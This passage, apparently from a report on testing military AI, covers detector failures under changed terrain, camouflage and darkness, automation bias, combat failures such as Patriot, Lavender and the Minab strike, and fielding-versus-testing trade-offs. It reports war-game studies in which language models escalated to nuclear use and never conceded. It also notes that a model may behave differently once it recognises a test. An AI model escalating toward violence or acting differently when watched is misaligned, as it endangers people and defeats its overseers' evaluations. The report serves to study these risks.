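Shaya used the newer collection to test the effect of changing terrain. A network trained on images of vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil identified 96.8 percent of vehicles in new images of those scenes. It identified 22.8 percent of vehicles among factories, city streets and woodland. This second test used almost 78,000 images, so the drop was not due to chance. Hiding the background raised the score to 30.8 percent, which means the new backgrounds caused only part of the drop. A model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at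 16.8 percent.

Accuracy also fell when the radar's downward viewing angle differed from those used in training. When training used only one angle, accuracy at that angle was between 83 and 89 percent. Accuracy averaged 57 percent at angles 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Testers could use such results to set a viewing-angle limit in an operating envelope. They would still have to check each angle, because accuracy at the 15-degree gap ranged from 37 to 73 percent.

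In Shaya's experiments, at a 45-degree gap, the network identified 22.4 percent of vehicles when it had no training images from the test angle. When it had such images for all but a few vehicle types, it identified only 9 percent of the vehicles of those few types, and mostly mistook them for types it had seen from that angle. A partial update could therefore raise a model's overall score while making it worse at recognising the vehicles that the new data left out.

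A new sensor can also reduce accuracy. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025), a model adapted to images from one satellite was substantially less accurate on images from another, especially at detecting clouds. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tried publicly available models and civilian datasets on military vehicles and concluded that training on data from the intended setting is still crucial.

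### Camouflage

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage and tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Its mean average precision fell from 86.6 to 56.8. This score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well a detector names each vehicle with how accurately it draws a box around it.

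The researchers then used an image generator to add camouflage to copies of the training photographs, and retrained the detector on a mix of one-quarter edited and three-quarters original images.

| Test photographs | Score after ordinary training | Score after training with edited images |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor | 75.4 | 70.9 |
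| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |

The edited images recovered a little under half of the overall loss without reducing performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. They did not help with multi-spectral covers, which the generator drew badly. The score for those covers rose to between 76 and 80 after the researchers adapted the generator using 14 real examples. Developers can therefore prepare a model for camouflage they know about, sometimes with very little data, but an enemy may use a kind the developers have never seen.

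Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. These scores therefore do not predict how well a drone high above would find a vehicle covered by netting.

An enemy can also try to disguise a vehicle as something harmless. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested whether a patterned patch on the hulls of uncrewed boats could fool camera-based detectors. The patch made detectors miss some boats, and glare and spray made misses more common, but it never made a detector label a boat as harmless. The experiment used only a few dozen images for each detector. None of these studies tested physical decoys such as inflatable tanks.

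### Darkness, dust and empty frames

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that look for people in drone images during civilian search and rescue. It tested them under nine simulated conditions, including smoke, rain and low light, each at three strengths. Both researchers are at Flower Mound High School in Texas, and they ran every test on a single consumer graphics card, so a basic stress test of image software need not be expensive.

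On one of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's two datasets, the detectors missed at most 11 percent of the people they had found in clear conditions, even in the heaviest rain. In the darkest images, which had about 4.5 percent of the original light, all three detectors found nobody in either dataset. The researchers describe that level as dim dusk rather than full darkness. Because simulated darkness might differ from real darkness, they also tested the software on 300 real drone images taken at night. It found 2 of the 759 people in them.

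Testing a detector in one condition can reveal little about how it will perform in another. The strongest smoke and dust reduced image contrast by almost the same amount, yet one detector found 39 percent of people in the smoke and only 6 percent in the dust.

Failures like these are harder for an operator to notice than a box drawn in the wrong place, because a frame in which the software has missed everyone looks the same as a frame with nobody in it. Extra training on moderately dark images improved the detectors' performance on the darkest simulated images but not on real night images, so anyone who tested only in simulation would have wrongly concluded that the extra training worked.

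Models cannot reliably warn their operators that conditions are unfamiliar, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). The program in the Air Force's 2021 experiment, for example, reported high confidence even though most of its answers were wrong. Ordinary software could measure the light and warn that it was too dark, but a similar check for unfamiliar terrain or a new kind of camouflage would be much harder to design.

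### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers began testing language models in simulated wars well before armed forces widely adopted the technology. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national decision-makers. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Those models are now obsolete, but researchers have run similar tests on later ones.

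Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran a much larger test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied the country that the model was advising and some of the wording, and ran every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

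In 76 of the scenarios, each model had to recommend how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate, choosing from five options that went from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, but nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that the next answer might be different. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers, and a less random setting might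 make a model more consistent. That would not necessarily make its advice better, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models. The country the models advised made a bigger difference. Averaged across the models, the share was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This gap is not necessarily a fault, because real nuclear policies differ. The scenarios have no agreed right answers, and no human experts answered them for comparison, so the study measures what models tend to recommend, not how often they are wrong.

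In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, where crises developed over a total of 329 turns. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the game's random accidents turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the available options were concessions or surrender.

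These rates look far higher than those of Jensen and colleagues, partly because Payne counts games rather than single answers. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of games that long. The rest of the difference probably comes from how the experiments were designed, since Payne's models were competing to win and Jensen's were giving advice.

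GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. There were few games of either kind, and those with deadlines also had different storylines. Even so, a tester who had run only games without a deadline would have judged GPT-5.2 to be cautious.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models in both studies. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested slightly newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt included language about coercion. Wording that stressed norms greatly reduced escalation. The study counted economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as escalation, so its results suggest that newer models are still sensitive to wording but do not show whether they still choose nuclear weapons. These models also have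 successors, which none of the studies tested.

Switching languages can change a model's advice, as rewording a prompt can. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in the same nuclear game and varied only the language. Some recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues. The problem also extends beyond games and multiple-choice questions. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that rewording a prompt could change the advice that older models wrote in their own words.

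A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it than in real use.

Officers are more likely to ask a model for help with a plan than to ask it whether to launch a nuclear weapon. *MA-Bench* (2026) grades military plans written by language models against American planning doctrine, penalising critical omissions heavily and giving no credit for fluent prose. It calls the evaluation of models for such work an open question. *WARBENCH* (2026) argues that most existing tests measure tactical success, such as enemy casualties or territory gained, rather than whether a plan stays within the law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tries to fill that gap by measuring how often models select civilian targets and how much civilian harm they tolerate.

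### Why the person and the software need a joint test

Suppose a program labels 100 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 90 right. An officer reviews each label and can reverse it. If the officer accepts every label, 90 of the final labels are right. If the officer corrects half of the ten errors and leaves the correct labels alone, 95 are right. But if the officer also reverses nine correct labels, only 86 are right, which is worse than the program alone. The program's own score is 90 in all three cases, so testing it without the officer would not reveal these differences.

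*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. A joint test has to measure both, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but gain nothing from the correct advice.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues measured over-reliance on AI in a simulated drone operation (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot then gave an opinion, which the researchers had secretly chosen at random. The participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

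In the first experiment, which had 135 people, participants reversed their answers 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent. In the second, which had 423 people, they reversed their answers 67 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. Participants changed their answers this often even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

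The task was a memory test, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it does not resemble real military target identification. The participants were students and members of the public who were often unsure of their answers, and nobody told them whether they were right. Deferring to a second opinion is understandable in that position, and the experiment shows how easily advice can sway people who cannot check it.

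Future officers did better on a task that let them check. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After giving a first answer, the cadets received advice that they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and they could then change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries.

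In the easier rounds, where all the identifying features were visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including ones where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of following it and the public had an 18 percent chance, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

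Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot prove it because the cadets had also volunteered, knew more about AI and took the test three years after the public did. They faced no real danger and made only ten identifications each, so the results are weak evidence of how a tired officer approving hundreds of targets would perform.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, and the number of trials suggests that this included people whose first answer already agreed with it.

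Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested as when they described it as still being tested. This is reasonable if the description is true, but a vague assurance that a system has passed its tests could lead them to trust it in conditions in which it was never tested.

Some obvious remedies may not work. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), an early detector helped people searching images for armed individuals raise fewer false alarms, but it did not clearly reduce how often they looked at an armed enemy and mistook him for a friend.

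Making software more accurate can lead its users to check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If an update cuts a program's errors from ten in 100 to two, its users may stop looking for the remaining errors. Testers therefore need to test the software and its users together again after a major improvement, as well as after a fault.

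## What use in combat shows about earlier testing

Combat involves danger, time pressure and hostile opponents that laboratory experiments lack, but by the time a system fails in combat, people already depend on it. The failure can still expose a gap in earlier testing. To find that gap, investigators need to know what testers had tried, what went wrong in combat, and whether a realistic test would have caught the problem.

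### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at threats. The computer follows rules that people wrote, so Patriot is an example of automation rather than modern AI, but official inquiries documented the system's failures in unusual detail.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired at only 11 targets in that campaign, 18 percent of them friendly aircraft. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.) The other nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, which Patriot crews had trained to engage. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of those engagements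 successful and the ninth probably so.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the missile hit it. The published summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors. One was the way Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It used an object's flight path and whether the object replied to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. The descending Tornado met the criteria, which programmers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was likely to have.

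The Tornado did not reply to the signal because its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Its operators lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

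The operators saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, although Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. They were also monitoring up to 50 other tracks, FlightGlobal reported. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

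Testers had seen much of this before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked, and the friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many exercises. Developers did not fully correct the classification errors in later software, and operators did not learn about them in training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's mistakes, but Hawley found that no test had checked this. Operators had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in keeping track of aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

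A trial of ordinary flights would almost certainly have missed the danger. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without a mistake.

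A far smaller stress test could have combined the two weaknesses testers already knew about, misclassification and unreliable identification. They could have sent a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder towards a battery run by an ordinary crew. They could also have run the test without an aircraft, because they can feed simulated tracks into real Patriot equipment, including friendly aircraft in realistic numbers. Both weaknesses were on record, so it was reasonable to ask for a test that combined them, even though nobody would have picked out the exact fatal combination in advance. Eight factors that can each be present or absent make 256 combinations, and this one looks more obvious in hindsight than it was.

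A later test supports this. The Army wrote new Patriot software to correct many of the problems from Iraq, trained a unit on it until the summer of 2006, and then put both through an operational test. Attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, whose team evaluated the soldiers' performance. The test revealed the fault, but the request to release the software mostly left out the problems with operators and their training.

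Hawley traces this to how the Army thought about testing. Testers treated soldiers' performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could cover, though operators new to a system often do not know what they are missing. When operators made mistakes in tests, officials tended to call them training problems that units could fix later, but the problems mostly went unfixed.

### Lavender in Gaza

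In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli-Palestinian outlets critical of the war in Gaza, that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to choose people to kill. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

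The sources also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that it was right about 90 percent of the time. The military then approved its general use. After that, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and pointed to its rule on independent review by analysts. It has not published records that would settle the dispute, so the following account of the test depends on Abraham's sources being right.

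If they are, the sample was large enough for its purpose. Suppose staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong. The true error rate would then probably be between about 7 and 14 percent, and checking thousands more names would only have narrowed that range. At 10 percent, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would not have been militants. In this case commanders knew the error rate from the test and accepted it, so better testing would have made little difference without a stricter limit on acceptable errors.

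The check had weaknesses too. One source said the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative. When the definition widened, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A 90 percent result under one definition does not show how accurate the system is under a broader one. Staff also had to check each name against other intelligence. If that intelligence contained the same mistake as Lavender's data, they would have counted a wrong answer as right.

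The sample also did not cover the rest of the process. A phone can pass from a militant to a relative after the software has scored its owner. Other software alerted the military when a marked person had come home, and one source said that strikes had often hit houses when the target was not there. A realistic test would have followed a sample of names through to the proposed strike and counted how many of the people in the building were intended targets.

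The 20-second review could have removed very few of these errors. If nearly all the people Lavender marked were men, confirming that a target was male would leave the error rate almost unchanged. Laboratory experiments on automation bias suggest that people often defer to a machine even when they have more information than the target's sex. Testers could have measured how well the review worked by adding names they knew to be wrong to the queue and counting how many the officers rejected, but Abraham's sources described no such trial.

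### Maven in the 2026 war on Iran

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System helped US forces identify priority targets and choose weapons for them during the campaign that began on February 28, 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, there were roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures do not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked on targets at the same time.

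The figures also do not show how accurate the system was, because public accounts do not separate correct strikes from mistaken ones. The only published accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024 and measure how well it spotted tanks, a small part of what it did in Iran. If even one strike in 1,000 hit something it should not have, there would have been 13 such strikes. To rule out a higher error rate beforehand, testers would have needed the system to make nearly 3,000 realistic recommendations without an error.

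Speed was a real gain, and planners valued it because targets such as missile launchers can move within hours. But testing whether the system does the job its users need would also require looking at what the strikes achieved. In July the commander of US forces in the region reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

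### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had aimed a Tomahawk cruise missile at the school and had committed a war crime. If so, the missile worked, and the fault lay in how the school came to be on a target list.

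The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released them by November 26, so the public's information about the cause comes from journalists, most of whose sources are anonymous.

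Their accounts agree most closely about the data. The United States had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility, which it no longer was. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times and the New York Times. Staff reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old imagery, and no one updated the database. More recent images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who did not compare the old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the record, as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out.

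The software may also have given a warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three people told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, the platform would have passed a test on its own, since the alerts appeared when they should have. The failure would have shown up only in a test with officers working through targets at wartime speed.

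The accounts disagree most about the part AI played. Semafor's sources blamed people and outdated information. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI technology was one of the causes, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports.

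These claims could all be true. Software can accurately display an outdated record, and officers can still trust it too much. The reported error was an outdated database entry, not an image of a school misclassified as a barracks, so tests of Maven's image recognition, however rigorous, would not have caught it.

A test of the whole process might have caught the problem. Before the war, testers could have chosen 1,000 sites from the real database and given analysts recent imagery and plenty of time to work out what each site was now used for. They could then have run the same sites through the normal process at full speed. If the analysts had found that 20 sites had changed from military to civilian use, the testers could have counted how many of those 20 the software or the officers removed. Such a test needs no weapons and reveals nothing to an enemy, but it is slow because someone has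 to check all 1,000 sites by hand. The military may have run a similar test in secret, but if the press accounts are right, either the test missed the problem or nobody acted on the result.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian units change their drones between missions, sometimes within days of discovering a fault. If a crew finds that Russian jamming cuts the radio link on one frequency, for example, it tells the manufacturer, which sends drones that use another. Ukrainians do not usually call this operational testing, but it involves ordinary users, real conditions and an enemy trying as hard as possible to make the system fail, which no test range can copy. News of a fault also travels much faster than it did with Patriot, whose known weaknesses lasted for years.

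The method is good at measuring whether a drone reaches its target. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of the small attack drones that Ukrainian pilots steered by video failed to reach their targets. One response was to add software that keeps the drone on course at the end of its flight, after jamming has cut off the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported the following month that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

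That is a large improvement, and a peacetime programme could easily have taken years to achieve it. However, the figures are rough and don't include the number of flights. In most of these drones, the pilot still picks the target and the software only follows it. A hit therefore shows that the software kept tracking the object the pilot chose, but not that the object was a legitimate target.

Evidence from the front is also incomplete in ways that make drones look more effective than they are. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Thirty hit their targets, 20 visibly miss, and 50 disappear when jamming cuts the video. A developer who receives only the complete recordings will see 30 hits in 50 flights, or 60 percent, when the real hit rate is 30 percent. The developer could probably learn the most from the missing flights.

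Results from a small number of flights can also mislead. If the old software hits three times in ten flights and the new version five times, a unit at war will sensibly switch to the new one. But two equally good versions, each with a 40 percent chance of hitting, would differ by at least two hits in about half of such comparisons. Developers who make many quick changes on such evidence will keep some that do nothing and discard some that help. Over thousands of flights, the useful changes should still prevail, provided that the enemy does not change tactics first.

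This form of testing is most likely to miss harm to civilians. Ukraine's government awards units points for strikes that they can prove on video, and the units can exchange the points for new drones. The videos give developers a large stock of real results, but the scheme gives crews little reason to record attacks that they rightly called off or that hit the wrong vehicle. Developers who train a model on those videos will therefore have few examples of what it should not attack.

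UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones killed 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. About nine in ten of these casualties were in territory that Ukraine controlled, where Russian drones attack. The figures show how much civilian harm a count of successful missions can leave out in a war where both sides constantly improve their drones. They are not an error rate for AI, because pilots steered most of the drones by video and some of the attacks appear to have been deliberate.

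Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer described the Minab strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. A trial on a range could measure much of what use at the front does not. Testers could drive military trucks among farm vehicles, ambulances and buses, and record how often the software locks on to the wrong vehicle or jumps to another when two cross. That would take a few days for each major version, which is a real delay for an army short of drones, but much shorter than a full peacetime programme.

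### Tracing a failure to software, data or people

Investigations of combat failures usually begin with a disaster. This can exaggerate how unreliable a system is, because nobody investigates correct decisions. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft in 2003, and they shot down two. Investigators can also underestimate how unreliable a system is. Minab became known because so many children died in one place and reporters could identify the missile. A strike that mistakenly killed one family in a remote house might never be counted as an error.

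Finding the cause is harder still when software, data and people all contribute. One approach is to replay the decision, changing one thing at a time. Investigators could load the software version used at the time, correct the database entry, and see whether the site is still recommended. Then they could restore the old entry and give the case to other officers, some with a few seconds to decide and some with an hour. If only the officers with an hour reject the target, haste was part of the cause. Investigators can do this only if the software version, the data and what the officers saw on their screens were saved. With a language model, they would also have to run every replay many times, because its answers vary.

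It is also hard to know what would have happened without the software. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had no modern AI, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Without Maven, planners in 2026 working from the same outdated record might also have chosen the school. They would probably have chosen fewer targets that day, but it is unknown whether they would have made fewer mistakes per target.

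Secrecy limits all of these inquiries, though not always permanently. Britain published its summary on the Tornado 14 months after the accident, and the Defense Science Board's unclassified summary followed eight months later. The full American reports stayed classified, but the summaries were detailed enough for outsiders to learn what had gone wrong. The Minab findings were at most nine months old in late November, so it is not yet unusual that they remain unpublished.

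Larry Lewis, an analyst who briefed the board on Patriot's performance and later advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He said that armed forces that do not assess the effects of their operations cannot tell whether their AI tools are making things better or worse. He added that they do not get features that would help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask suppliers for them.

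## Arguments for and against fielding before testing is complete

While a system is being tested, soldiers keep using the equipment they already have, and some may die who would have survived with the new system.

### The case for speed

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It also expects early use to improve the systems. It wants to give operators AI, gather their feedback "within days not years" and send out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. In a speech that month, Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treated barriers such as testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

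The argument for early fielding is strongest when an enemy changes tactics faster than a test programme can finish. A drone that spends a year in trials may reach the front having been shown to resist only the previous year's jamming. If it had been fielded sooner, its users would have discovered the new jamming on their first flight against it.

Some commanders say early adoption has already helped. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the 2026 war on Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury, AFSOC*). He said the service had turned to available machine-learning tools out of necessity. His claim is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it describes the kind of benefit that a delay would forfeit.

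Supporters of early fielding also object to comparing AI with perfection. Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force until 2025, argued in July 2026 that AI should be compared with people, who get tired and frightened. He said that once AI makes better decisions than a person about whom to kill, the armed forces should "let the AI do it" (Military Times, 2026). The same reasoning supports comparing AI with older weapons. An unguided rocket that lands 200 metres off target may kill more bystanders than an AI-guided drone that occasionally attacks the wrong truck.

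But Kendall also said the Air Force had to test that the AI did what its designers intended, be confident that it was better, and expect it to outperform a person at their best from the start. His evidence was a flight in an AI-controlled F-16, which he judged as good as the best pilots at the manoeuvres it flew. In the 2024 figures for Maven, however, soldiers identified tanks more accurately than the program did, though more slowly.

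### RAND's case for imperfect driverless cars

The most detailed argument for early release concerns driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, driverless cars went on sale in 2020, when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and were about 90 percent safer by 2035. They saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, and the cars saved 580,000 lives. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future the researchers tried.

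Two mechanisms produce this result. Early cars prevent some deaths during the years when the others would still be in development, and they improve faster because they drive more miles. Kalra acknowledged that public anger over one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the best moment for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (Her husband had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, which RAND disclosed and said had no influence on the work.)

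The model starts from cars that are already 10 percent safer than human drivers. RAND noted that no accepted method existed for checking whether a car had reached such a threshold, so the study shows what to do once testers have established that a system is better, but not how to establish it. The second mechanism is also weaker for weapons, because they get little real use in peacetime and their mistakes in combat may go unrecorded.

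### The cost of delay in numbers

Suppose an army has new software that warns convoys about roadside bombs. If it works, it saves 5 lives a month compared with current methods. If it has a hidden defect, such as missing bombs after heavy rain, drivers who trust it take roads they would otherwise have avoided, and 15 more people die each month. Six months of testing would certainly reveal the defect, and engineers could then fix it at once. The army can wait for the results or field the software now while testing it.

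Over those six months, early fielding saves 30 lives if the software is sound and costs 90 if it is defective. If the chance of a defect is p, the expected number of lives saved is:

30 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 30 − 120p

Fielding at once is better than waiting only if the chance of a defect is below 25 percent. By not waiting, the army can expect to save 18 lives if the chance is 10 percent, but to lose 18 more than it would by waiting if the chance is 40 percent.

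The length of the tests does not affect the 25 percent threshold, because each extra month increases the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion. The threshold does depend heavily on other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Fielding at once is better if the chance of a defect is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 25% |
| The defect costs 45 lives a month | 10% |
| Current methods are nearly as good, so the software saves only 1 life a month | About 6% |
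| Users notice the defect after a month, and the army withdraws the software until the tests end | About 67% |
| The army skips the tests, and nobody notices the defect for two years | About 6% |

The last two rows account for much of the disagreement about the Pentagon's strategy. If users notice defects quickly, as soldiers would with a crashed drone, early fielding makes sense even for a system that is probably faulty. If fielding replaces testing and the defect is hard to see, early fielding is reckless unless the system is almost certainly sound. For example, soldiers may never learn that a program recommended the wrong building.

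The army also has to estimate the chance of a defect before running the tests that would reveal it, and the people most eager to field a system are likely to make the lowest estimates. The Pentagon test office found only 4 of 11 systems operationally effective in fiscal 2025. Most shortfalls would not kill anyone, but that record gives little reason to assume that a new system is sound.

### Two failures and a success

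The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that had three serious faults. It ran about 10 feet deeper than its setting, so it often passed under its target. Its magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship, often fired too early or not at all. The firing pin in its contact exploder tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. The Navy had fired very few live torpedoes in peacetime because they were expensive.

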